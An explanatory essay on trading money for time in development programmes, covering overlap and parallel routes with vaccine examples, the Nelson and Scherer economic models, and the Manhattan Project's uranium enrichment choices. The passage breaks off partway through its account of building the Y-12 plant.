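# Compressing development timelines by running stages in parallel at risk

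## What it means to run stages in parallel at risk

Developing a vaccine, an aircraft or a weapon usually goes in stages: design, testing, building a factory, and production. Managers normally wait for good results from one stage before paying for the next, so that if a test fails, they haven't already paid for a factory. A sponsor in a hurry can instead start building the factory while the test is still running, or back several designs at once in case the favourite fails. Either choice tends to save time but waste some money.

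How much calendar time can a rich government or company save by running stages in parallel at risk, how much does it cost, and at what point does spending more stop helping? Most of the evidence comes from a few very large programmes. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once. Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020, paid for doses before trial results were available. The US military has often bought missiles and aircraft before it finished testing them. The same question now applies to AI research, where a handful of companies have a great deal of money and would like to go faster. A small invented example will introduce the ideas.

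### A vaccine in 21 months, or in 15

Suppose a company with a candidate vaccine must run a trial (6 months), build a factory (12 months), and then release the vaccine (3 months), which includes testing the finished batches, satisfying an inspector and shipping. One after another, these steps take 21 months. If construction starts on day one, alongside the trial, the trial ends in month 6, the factory opens in month 12, and the vaccine is out in month 15. The company saves six months, although each step takes as long as before.

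Spending is *at risk* when the payer commits it before knowing the result that would justify it, and loses some or all of it if that result is bad. For example, a company might start building a $120 million vaccine factory when the vaccine's trial begins, paying $10 million a month. By the end of the trial, it has spent $60 million. If the vaccine fails, the company loses all of that, because a half-built factory is worth nothing to anyone else. A company that waited for the result would have lost nothing on the factory. The company can risk less by starting construction partway through the trial.

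| Factory starts | Vaccine is out | Factory money spent when the trial ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the trial (month 6) | Month 21 | None |
| Halfway through the trial (month 3) | Month 18 | $30 million |
| On day one | Month 15 | $60 million |

*Serial time* is the calendar time that steps take when they must follow one another, because each needs the result of the one before. Releasing the vaccine has to come after making it, because inspectors cannot test batches that do not exist yet. But builders can pour concrete for the factory without knowing whether the vaccine works, and only the payer's caution kept them waiting. Much of what looks like serial time on a schedule is waiting caused by caution, and at-risk spending can remove only that part.

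The six-month figure is invented, but the real figure for Covid vaccines was similar. In BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 vaccine push lacks a key ingredient*, Gary Disbrow, then acting director of the US agency that funds emergency medicines, said that waiting for the final trial results would have delayed the start of manufacturing by six to eight months.

### Where more money stops helping

Suppose the company now spends spare money on doubling the number of clinics in the trial, and gets an answer in 4 months rather than 6. The vaccine still comes out in month 15, because the factory still opens in month 12. Once the two steps overlap, no amount of spending on the trial will bring the total below 15 months.

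The longest chain of dependent steps in a project is its *critical path*. Here it is the factory followed by the release. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, explains that this path determines the earliest date on which a programme can finish. Steps off the path have *float*, the amount by which they can slip before the finish slips too. The trial has six months of it. (A late trial would still hurt, since more of the factory money would be gone before the answer came.)

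In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described a way to find the critical path by computer, which they had developed for construction projects at the chemical company DuPont. They had originally called the path the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the name "critical path" came from the people behind PERT, a similar planning system that the US Navy was using for its Polaris missile. The first live test was a $10 million chemical plant, which the planners broke into 393 jobs, only about a tenth of them critical. They calculated that the plant could open two months earlier than the official estimate at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% rise in the direct costs that vary with the schedule. They thought a manager who did not know which jobs were critical would have quoted many times that price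 and then tried to speed up every job.

Those savings were theoretical, since DuPont did not manage the construction by the test schedule. In a later test at a DuPont works in Louisville, maintenance planners used the method for plant shutdowns and cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mostly through better analysis. Kelley and Walker expected that speeding up the critical jobs would reduce it to 78.

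Cheap ways to save time run out for two reasons. First, shortening one critical job makes other jobs critical too, so saving another month requires speeding up several jobs at once. Second, every job has a minimum duration, which Kelley and Walker call its *crash duration*. In the invented vaccine example, we can assume that the trial takes at least 4 months, because doctors have to wait to see who falls ill. The factory takes at least 8 months and the release at least 2. If the company rushes every step but runs them in sequence, it finishes in 14 months, only slightly better than the 15 it took by overlapping alone. If it rushes the steps and overlaps them, it finishes in 10. Those 10 months are the *serial floor*, the duration that no amount of spending can reduce with the tools available at the time.

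The phrase "with the tools of the day" matters in that definition because an invention can lower the floor. When an audience member asked whether a job's cost really varies linearly with its duration, Kelley added that for some jobs it does not even vary continuously, giving concrete as an example. Ordinary concrete takes a long time to set and quick-setting concrete a short time, with nothing in between. Adding workers does not make concrete set faster, but changing the material does. Money may encourage new inventions, but it cannot guarantee them by a particular date.

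This arithmetic suits construction better than research. Kelley and Walker assumed that each job ends before the next one in its chain begins, and that planners know roughly how long each will take. They outlined the mathematics for uncertain durations but left the hard part unsolved. In research, planners may not even know which jobs to put on the diagram, because a failed trial can force them to look for another vaccine.

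### Three ways to buy time

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) looks back on the study of American weapons programmes he published with Merton Peck in 1962, and lists three ways of trading money for time in development. A sponsor can put more talent on a step, overlap the steps, or support several approaches side by side, and these methods waste money in quite different circumstances.

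Adding people or machines to a single step brings diminishing returns. Kelley and Walker mention a job where a manager could assign ten men to a space with room for five. When their planners estimated the cost of doing jobs faster at the chemical plant, they had to add an allowance for congestion because larger crews get in each other's way. Sometimes there aren't enough people. One schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%. The sponsor bears the extra cost of a crowded step whether or not the project succeeds, but it does get a completed step for the money.

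*Overlapping stages* means starting a later stage before an earlier one has finished, as the company did with its factory. Defence writers call it concurrency. How much work is wasted depends on what the earlier stage finds. If the trial fails, the company abandons the factory. If the vaccine works, but only at twice the planned dose, the builders have to alter what they have built. *Overlapping design and build cycles in product development* treats this rework as the inherent risk of overlapping, to be weighed against the time saved. If finished units have already left the factory, the sponsor must *retrofit* them, changing each one to fix a fault that later testing found. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, warn that careless overlapping can raise the effort and cost of a project and leave a worse product.

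So the timing of bad news matters a great deal. If most vaccine failures become apparent in the second month of the trial, the company usually loses $20 million rather than $60 million. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, which examined 140 completed electronics projects, offers some statistical support for this. It argues that overlap saves more time when a project can settle its main uncertainties early.

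*Parallel routes* are two or more different approaches to one goal, pursued at the same time, when success in any one of them would be enough. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, objected to calling this duplication. The designs differ, so the teams are not doing the same work twice. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) write in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* that the sponsor gets better information for choosing between the approaches and a hedge against a bad outcome.

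Suppose a company has two candidate vaccines, each with a 60% chance of passing its trial and each needing its own kind of factory. If the company develops them one at a time, overlapping each trial with factory construction, it finishes in month 15 if the first candidate works and in month 21 if only the second does. If it develops both from day one, it finishes in month 15 either way. That saves six months in the 24% of cases where the first vaccine fails and the second succeeds. This figure assumes the two failures are unrelated; two vaccines that rest on the same mistaken idea will fail together, which makes the second a poor hedge. But running both candidates at once loses the company at least $60 million in every case, because it must abandon at least one half-built factory, whereas overlapping the trial and factory for a single candidate costs nothing extra if the trial goes well.

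Sponsors often combine the two. In April 2020 Bill Gates said that his foundation would fund factories for seven possible coronavirus vaccines before testing had shown which ones worked. He expected to pick two at most and waste a few billion dollars on the others, which he thought worth it because the pandemic was costing the economy trillions (Hamilton, 2020, *Bill Gates is funding new factories for potential coronavirus vaccines*). This was a plan, so it doesn't show what the spending achieved. A factory that can make more than one of the candidates would reduce the waste, and the US government hoped to reuse capacity this way where the successful vaccine allowed it.

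A sponsor choosing among these methods faces a *time-cost trade-off* between how soon it can expect to finish and how much it can expect to pay. For the company with one vaccine, the trial has a 40% chance of failing, and failure would cost it $60 million in factory spending, so overlapping adds $24 million to its expected cost.

Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disputed the trade-off at an informal meeting in the early 1960s, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever had overheads in mind. He could be right in the case of the invented company, which has to keep paying staff and rent for as long as the project runs. Overlapping saves six months of these costs in the 60% of cases where the vaccine works, so if they come to more than about $6.7 million a month, the fast plan is also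 cheaper on average. Peck and Scherer had allowed for this. They claimed that once a project has cut out the delays that only add overheads, going faster still costs more.

### Whose risk it is

The funding method determines who loses money when an attempt fails. Under *push funding*, a sponsor pays for attempts as developers make them, so the sponsor bears the loss. Under *pull funding*, the sponsor pays only for a successful result, so the developer bears the loss. An official told reporters in 2020 that private drug companies would not normally build a factory ahead of the evidence because of the financial risk, according to the 433rd Airlift Wing's *Operation Warp Speed accelerates COVID-19 vaccine development*. The government took on much of that risk for Covid vaccines.

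The 15-month plan does not add to the risk for people who receive the vaccine. The trial still lasts its full 6 months and the inspectors still have their 3, so nobody gets a dose that a cautious company would have withheld. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made this point when defending its own programme, writing in its *Fact Sheet* that starting industrial manufacture before the trials had shown safety and efficacy raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

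That is true of a factory, which checks nothing, but it would not be true of every stage. Suppose the company saves another three months by shipping doses in month 12 instead of month 15, while inspectors are still testing the batches. On a schedule this looks just like starting the factory early, because one stage begins before another has finished. But if the inspectors find a contaminated batch in month 14, people will already have had the injections, and the payer cannot absorb that loss for them. Kelley and Walker had a version of the same rule for building sites. If one job would endanger another job's workers, the planner must schedule the two in sequence, even if it is technically possible to do them at the same time.

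Users are as safe as they would have been under the 21-month plan only if the company is also willing to abandon the factory and take the loss when the trial fails. A company that has already spent $60 million has more reason than one that waited for the trial to hope for a favourable result, and to argue with the people who report an unfavourable one.

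## When parallel work is worth its cost: the economic models

A sponsor willing to pay for speed must still decide how much to spend on it. Economists studied this question from the late 1950s, mostly for American weapons development, and most of their findings can be explained using only probabilities and averages.

### What a month is worth

In their 1962 book, Peck and Scherer drew the time-cost trade-off as a curve, plotting a project's expected cost against its expected duration. Speeding up a very slow project at first makes it cheaper, because it saves on overheads. Beyond the cheapest point, each month saved costs more than the one before.

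Their rule for choosing a point on the curve is to keep speeding up until the next month saved would cost more than it is worth. Suppose an air force would gain $5 million from having a new missile one month sooner. If saving the first month costs $2 million, the second $4 million and the third $7 million, the air force should pay to save the first two months but not the third. A more valuable missile would justify a faster and more wasteful project.

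In Scherer's later and more exact version, the value of a month is the benefit that the finished project would have yielded during it. Let C(T) be the cost of finishing at time T, v(T) the monthly benefit at that time, and r the interest rate that the sponsor uses to discount future money. The best finishing date is the one at which

−C′(T) = v(T) × e^(−rT)

The left side is the extra cost of finishing slightly sooner, and the right side is the discounted benefit of doing so. This assumes the benefits end on a fixed date, as they would for a weapon that will be obsolete by a certain year no matter when it enters service. If a delay only postpones the same benefits, it costs much less, roughly the interest on them.

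Saving a month may also be worth more to the public than to the company, which counts only the benefits it can charge for. Where that is so, Scherer notes, society should want more parallel routes than a profit-seeking company would choose, although a race to be first may narrow the gap.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961, the RAND economist Richard Nelson published an example in which adding a second parallel route lowers the expected total cost. As Scherer recounts it, an air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from, but cannot tell in advance which are good. Building and flying a prototype of each design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise the design is poor, and getting it to work takes another $100 million and 50 months.

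If the air force builds one prototype and develops it whatever the tests show, it can expect the following, in millions of dollars and in months:

Cost: 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90

Time: 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58

Now suppose it builds prototypes of two designs at once and develops a good one if it has one. The chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one good design:

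Cost: 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88

Time: 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8

On average, the second prototype saves seven months and a net $2 million. It makes a difference only when the first design is poor and the second is good, which happens 24% of the time, but in those cases it saves the air force $50 million and 30 months. The average saving before paying for the prototype is therefore $12 million, and the prototype costs $10 million.

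A third prototype makes a difference only when the first two designs are both poor and the third is good, which happens 14.4% of the time. It saves $7.2 million on average, less than its own cost, so the expected total rises to $90.8 million while the expected time falls to 46.5 months. Each prototype beyond the second raises the expected cost and shortens the expected time by less than the one before. However many the air force builds, it cannot finish in under 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. Nelson recommended three prototypes, assuming that each month saved was worth $1 million.

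Nelson had compared the parallel plans with building one prototype and keeping it, however bad it turned out to be. Scherer pointed out that a patient sponsor could instead drop a poor design after testing it and try another. He worked out the cost of doing this in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), and in 2011 he added how long it would take. If the air force tries up to three designs one at a time, and develops the third regardless of its results, it can expect to wait 65.7 months and pay $80.4 million, which is less than any of the parallel plans would cost.

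The best plan depends on how much a month is worth. Going from the three-stage series to two parallel prototypes costs an extra $7.6 million and saves 14.9 months, so it is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $0.51 million. The same division gives the other thresholds.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Best of these plans when a month is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
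| Up to three prototypes in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | Less than $0.51 million |
| One prototype, kept regardless | $90 million | 58 months | Never |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months | $0.51 million to $0.65 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.65 million to $2.2 million |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million to $4.8 million |
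| Five in parallel | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | More than $4.8 million |

The air force can also combine the two approaches by building prototypes in parallel and starting a second round only if the first goes badly. On Nelson's figures, starting with two prototypes and building two more only if both are poor costs $83.7 million and takes 51.1 months. This is $4.3 million cheaper than two prototypes with no second round, but takes about nine days longer. Starting with three and allowing a second round of three costs $88.8 million and takes 45.7 months. That is both cheaper and faster than three alone, because starting again with fresh designs is on average quicker and cheaper than finishing a poor one.

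Scherer reached a similar conclusion from a larger calculation that more closely resembled drug discovery. Each experiment took a year, cost $1,000 and had a 1% chance of success, and a success paid $25,000 a year until year 25. If the sponsor had to run every experiment in the first year, the most profitable number was 108. If it could use two years, the most profitable plan was to run 87 in the first year and another 87 in the second only if the first batch failed. The expected duration rose from 1 year to 1.42, but the chance of success rose from 66% to 83%, and profits were substantially higher. Spreading the work over three or four years added little more.

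In all these examples, the sponsor runs parallel routes while they are cheap and then picks one. Nelson (1959) had already recommended this in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* for the early stages of a programme, especially where the sponsor wants a large technical advance, does not know which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the whole system's cost. His fighter only just fits that description. If a prototype cost more than $12 million, even a second one would no longer pay for itself, and the air force would have to justify it by the time it saved.

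### When to start the next stage early

Overlapping stages is a different bet, because the sponsor has only one design or one vaccine.

Let p be the chance that the first stage succeeds, and K the money that the sponsor will lose on the second stage if the first fails. Starting early saves s months, each worth V. If the first stage succeeds, the sponsor gains V × s and loses nothing. If the first stage fails, it loses K. An early start is therefore worthwhile on average when

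p × V × s > (1 − p) × K

or, dividing both sides by p,

V × s > K × (1 − p) / p

Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of passing its trial, and starting its factory early would save three months but put $1 billion at risk. The fraction (1 − p)/p is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the three months together must be worth more than $4 billion, or $1.33 billion each. Very few products earn that much. If the chance of success were 80%, the fraction would be 1/4, and each month would need to be worth only about $83 million. The $6.7 million a month for the invented vaccine company came from the same rule.

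Raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% divides the threshold by sixteen, whereas halving the cost of the factory only halves it. This is a reason to overlap late stages more readily than early ones, since a product that has passed several tests is more likely to succeed, although late stages may also be more expensive.

A sponsor can also wait for partial results before it starts building. Suppose that halfway through those three months, they raise the drug's chances from 20% to 50%. If the sponsor starts building then, it can still save a month and a half, and it puts only half as much money at risk. The threshold falls from $1.33 billion a month to $333 million.

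The rule so far leaves out rework. If rework costs R on average when the first stage succeeds, the months saved must be worth more than R + K(1 − p)/p. Rework can also reduce the number of months saved.

The size of R depends on the two stages. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney reject the common advice to overlap development activities as much as possible. They set out conditions under which different kinds of overlap suit a given pair of activities, and apply them to electronic pagers and car doors. Roughly, overlap adds little cost when the first stage settles early what the second stage needs to know, or when late changes are easy to make. A toolmaker can order steel for the die that presses a car door as soon as the designers know the door's approximate size. If the toolmaker cuts the final curve before the designers have settled it, the die may have to be scrapped.

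To use these models, a sponsor must estimate p, K and V. Abernathy and Rosenbloom studied real and simulated projects in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* and found that managers could collect the economic data needed to choose between parallel and sequential work, and that ignoring such data was costly. The estimates need not be precise. In the drug example, a sponsor who thinks a month is worth $50 million can reject the early start without knowing whether the chance of success is 20% or 30%.

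### How many routes to back

When several routes might reach the same goal, the sponsor cares about the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of n routes has the same chance p of success, and their failures are unrelated, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n approaches fail, where p is each approach's chance of success. In Scherer's 1966 paper, ten approaches with a 20% chance of success each give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The first approach contributes 20 percentage points of that, the fifth about 8 and the tenth less than 3. Another ten would raise the total only from 89% to 99%.

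The nth route is worth adding if it costs less than p(1 − p)^(n−1) times the value of success, where p is each route's chance of succeeding. If success is worth $1 billion, and each route costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of succeeding, a sponsor should back seven. If success is worth $2 billion, the sponsor should back ten, so doubling the value adds only three routes.

Having chosen ten routes, the sponsor must still decide how many to run at once. Suppose each takes one round of work, and the sponsor stops after any round that produces a success. Scherer's formulas then give these averages:

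| Routes per round | Expected number of rounds | Expected number of routes paid for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Running two routes at a time instead of one saves two rounds and adds the cost of half a route. Running ten at a time instead of five saves only a third of a round and adds the cost of more than three routes. The cost curve rises as Peck and Scherer's does, but here the extra cost comes entirely from paying for routes that an earlier success would have made unnecessary, not from crowding too many workers onto one job.

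The exact timetable matters less. With 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, the cheapest way to spread them over six rounds is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, which holds most of them back in case an early one succeeds. Scherer calculated that this saves only 3.3% compared with running ten in every round.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that failures are unrelated. Suppose all ten routes rest on one scientific idea, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each route has a 40% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each route still has a 20% chance on its own. But the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now just under 50%, compared with 89% for unrelated routes, and adding more routes based on the same idea cannot raise it above 50%. The sponsor would do better to pay for one route based on a different idea, even a less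 promising one, than for another based on the same idea.

Scherer thought this was a particular danger inside a single organisation, where parallel teams tend to follow the approach its senior scientists favour. His "glaring example" was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to absorb the heat of re-entry in missile warheads. A sponsor who wants the teams' failures to be unrelated may therefore need to fund separate organisations.

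In the models so far, a second success is worth nothing. That is reasonable for a sponsor who needs one working bomb or fuel, but many sponsors want to choose the best of several successes, and the best can be worth far more than the average. In the studies of innovation that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. He simulated this with darts thrown at a board of 100 squares, each with a hidden prize, most small and a few enormous. At $6,000 a dart, a player with perfect aim would throw about 22 darts, one at each profitable square, while a player who hit squares at random did best on average with 50. The results were erratic because a few enormous prizes strongly affected the averages. Still, they suggest that a sponsor looking for something exceptional has reason to back more routes than one who only needs something that works.

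### What parallel attempts cannot learn

In Nelson's model, the air force learns nothing about its second design from testing its first. In real research, a failed attempt often shows what to try next, but teams that all start on the same day cannot use that information. Scherer pointed out in 1966 that a project can benefit from learning only if at least some attempts wait until others have finished. Learning therefore makes the slower plans cheaper and somewhat quicker, but it does not help the plan that runs every attempt at once.

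He also considered whether a faster plan could be cheaper. Parallel teams might exchange ideas as they go, share expensive equipment or work harder because they have rivals. He doubted that these effects were usually strong enough to lower the total cost. He thought that ideas from a finished attempt probably help a later one more than two unfinished attempts help each other, and that a few competitors are enough to get most of the benefit of rivalry. But he acknowledged that there was little evidence either way.

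*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models the simplest kind of learning, elimination. A designer has several candidates, exactly one of which is the best solution, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is that one. Suppose there are six candidates, all equally likely to be the best. Testing all six at once takes one round and six tests. Testing them one at a time takes an average of 3.5 rounds and 3.5 tests, and testing them in two batches of three takes an average of 1.5 rounds and 4.5 tests. Of these three plans, testing everything at once is best only if a round of delay costs more than three tests.

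The paper's general result is that expensive tests favour working in series and slow tests favour working in parallel. The paper uses this to explain a change in the drug industry. New methods made it far cheaper to produce and screen chemical compounds, and companies that had tested perhaps five or ten at a time began to test hundreds or thousands. In car design, computer simulation cut the waiting time for some tests almost to zero. When results come back that fast, a designer loses little by waiting for each one before choosing the next test, and avoids building prototypes that an earlier result would have ruled out. So a better testing tool can make work more parallel or more sequential, depending on whether it mainly cuts the cost of a test or the wait for its result.

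The value of parallel work also depends on whether the parts of a design can be tested separately. Loch and colleagues repeat an example that the economist Herbert Simon used, of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test complete combinations faces 100^10 of them. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Engineers call a design modular when its parts can be tested separately like this. Teams can then work on different parts at the same time without adding to the total number of tests. When every part affects every other, they have to test combinations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

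Elimination assumes that the designer can at least list the candidates. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, simulated projects in which the team does not know all the factors that will decide success. They compared trial and error, in which a team changes its plans as it learns, with "selectionism", in which it runs several approaches independently and picks the best at the end. Trial and error did better when the team could not test its work in realistic conditions, probably because selectionism only helps if the team can tell which approach is best.

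Their simulations also qualify the usual advice to try more approaches in parallel when a problem is more complex. The advice held when the team knew which factors mattered, but when the team didn't know, the best number of parallel trials sometimes fell as complexity rose, because each trial revealed less about how its approach would perform. This is a serious limitation for research that breaks new ground, where a sponsor may be most tempted to try everything at once.

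### What speed has cost in industry

These models assume a time-cost curve, which is hard to measure because a sponsor develops a product once, at one speed, and nobody sees what it would have cost at another. One way round this is to ask the managers, as Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues did for 29 new products. They complained in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (1971) that economists had "little or no information" on how far extra spending could bring a product to market sooner. They compared how long the projects took with the duration that would have earned the most profit in a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*. The comparison is reliable only if the managers judged the costs and benefits correctly.

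Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated time-cost curves for 20 projects to build factories abroad using American technology, and found that going faster cost more. He measured this as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shrinks by 1%. The elasticity was higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially, both of which are typical of the programmes governments tend to rush.

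A much larger study, *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), points the other way. It examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that finishing a month sooner would have made the average project $6.3 million cheaper. About 12% of the projects had reached the point where going faster costs more. The other 88% were on the wasteful part of Peck and Scherer's curve, where a slow project's extra cost comes mostly from the delay itself. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida think companies reach the expensive part of the curve less often than researchers had assumed. They do not conclude that speed is free, although their results seem to support General Schriever's view that the fastest way is the cheapest. Larger firms, and those with more experienced managers, tended to waste less time.

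Such statistics can mislead because the same trouble can make a project both late and expensive. Williamson reports a correlation of 0.57 between schedule overruns and cost overruns in weapons programmes, and quotes Peck and Scherer as having seen the same pattern in 1962. They saw no contradiction with their trade-off curve. A missile whose engine keeps exploding will be late and over budget, but its overruns don't show what it would have cost to develop a sound missile six months faster. The oil and gas results do suggest that a sponsor in a hurry look first for delays that cost money and achieve nothing.

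## The Manhattan Project's several routes to enriched uranium

Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example when he argued for parallel routes in 1959. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, pursued several routes to enriched uranium but did not end up choosing the best one, unlike the air force in Nelson's fighter example.

Uranium atoms come in several kinds, called isotopes, which differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction that a uranium bomb needs. To make one, engineers have to *enrich* the uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 from under 1% to most of the total. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by their weight, which differs by about 1%. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010),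 an official history from the US Department of Energy, reports that one of the laboratory instruments of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram.

American scientists considered four methods:

- *Gaseous diffusion* pushes a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, and the plant repeats the step thousands of times.
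- *Electromagnetic separation* sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more, so that the two kinds land in different collectors.
- A *centrifuge* spins the gas very fast, as a cream separator spins milk, and draws off the lighter part near the centre.
- *Liquid thermal diffusion* puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot pipe and rise to the top.

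There was also a way to avoid enrichment, by using a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, another bomb material.

### The decision of May 1942

In October 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the electromagnetic method, wrote to a colleague about the danger of hesitating (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Breakthroughs*, 2014). He thought it would be no calamity if research showed that uranium had no military use, but it might be a disaster if uranium did have one and the United States failed to develop it first. He was therefore willing to risk a great deal of money on a poor chance of success. The sums still looked modest. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that the country could separate enough uranium-235 for $50 million to $100 million.

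By the following spring, the United States was at war, and three enrichment methods and the plutonium route were all serious candidates. The scientists had briefly considered thermal diffusion in 1940 and rejected it. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, told James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, to get recommendations from the heads of the research programmes, regardless of cost. According to Gosling, when the programme heads met on 23 May 1942, they could not identify a front-runner and were unwilling to abandon any method, so they recommended developing all four as fast as possible, through pilot plants and into planning for full production.

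In a memo that Lenfle quotes, Conant had already explained to Bush why pursuing several methods at once made sense. He wrote that the methods looked equally promising but would not all take the same time, and that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Anyone who discarded some of them now "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

This argument differs slightly from Nelson's. In Nelson's example, the second prototype is insurance against a poor first design. Conant expected several of the methods to work, and wanted whichever would work soonest. Suppose each method's delay is independent of the others and equally likely to be any length from 0 to 12 months. A sponsor who backs one method can expect a delay of 6 months. The fastest of two methods will be 4 months late on average, the fastest of three 3 months, and the fastest of four 2.4 months. Backing all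 four therefore saves an average of 3.6 months, 2 of which come from adding the second method.

In *Conant & the Bomb*, Hershberg quotes Conant's warning that "three months' delay might be fatal", since a dozen German bombs dropped on England might make an invasion possible. Conant thought the Germans could be as much as a year ahead. Promising research results added to his concern, because if several methods were likely to work, German scientists would probably find one too. He acknowledged that there was much less reason to bet heavily if the military thought the bomb would merely supplement other weapons.

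He also had a less scientific reason for backing every method. He told Bush that disappointed scientists might take their case to the public or to the country's leading physicists unless he gave "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions". This concern would have favoured funding every method even if one had been clearly ahead, so the decision is only partial evidence of how a sponsor values time.

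Conant later played down his part. In Groueff's *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965), he said he remembered nothing about the meeting and pointed out from the record that he had not voted. He also stressed that the committee had proposed an all-out effort if the urgency justified one, and he thought only the president had the information to judge that. He did not know whether Roosevelt had weighed the bomb against the other needs of the war or had simply agreed. According to Hershberg, Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June and asked only one important question, whether Bush had the money.

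### How the favourite kept changing

The experts' opinions over the next year and a half suggest that Conant was right to distrust an early choice. This table, drawn from Gosling, lists the enrichment methods that the project's advisers and leaders considered best.

| Date | Whose judgement | Favoured method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | Many American scientists | Centrifuge |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee, which advised the British government | Gaseous diffusion |
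| March 1942 | Bush, reporting to Roosevelt | Electromagnetic |
| May 1942 | The programme heads | No favourite |
| November 1942 | The project's scientific and military committees | Electromagnetic |
| December 1942 | A review committee under Warren Lewis | Gaseous diffusion |
| Late summer 1943 | General Leslie Groves, the project's commander | Electromagnetic, fed by gaseous diffusion |

Groves was an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. He took command in September 1942 and wanted the choice of methods settled by the end of the year. That autumn Lawrence's team was so far ahead that the scientific committee considered staking everything on the electromagnetic method, until Conant talked them out of it. The centrifuge was faring worst. The engineering company Westinghouse could not stop its model from vibrating, and parts kept breaking during trial runs. Conant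 told Bush in October that it was the "weakest horse", and the project's military committee cancelled it on 12 November. (Centrifuges did eventually become the standard way to enrich uranium, but long after the war.)

Gaseous diffusion remained in the programme after the November meetings, but with a low priority. The team at Columbia University had not yet produced any uranium-235, and nobody knew how to make a barrier that was both fine enough and resistant to the corrosive gas. Within weeks, however, Lewis, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three representatives of the chemical company DuPont ranked it first after a two-week tour of the laboratories. They recommended only a small electromagnetic plant because they doubted that Lawrence's machines could ever make enough uranium-235 to matter.

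Conant disagreed. As he understood it, a gaseous diffusion plant would deliver no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running. The electromagnetic plant had many separate units that could each start as soon as they were ready, so if everything went well it might supply enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. He and the Lewis committee compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant, and on 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved that plant and a full-scale gaseous diffusion plant.

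### Full-scale plants without pilot plants

Companies usually test a new industrial process in a pilot plant, a small working version, before paying for the full one. The May 1942 plan had included pilot plants, but in November the committees decided to skip them and go straight from the laboratory to full-scale construction. The project was now overlapping stages as well as pursuing several routes in parallel.

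The Army built the electromagnetic plant, code-named Y-12, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It was made up of "racetracks", large loops of magnets and vacuum tanks. In January 1943 Groves shocked his contractors by demanding that the first racetrack, with 96 tanks, be running by 1 July. They broke ground on 18 February, a month before they settled the design. Lawrence's laboratory kept finding improvements, and builders worked faster than draughtsmen could produce blueprints.

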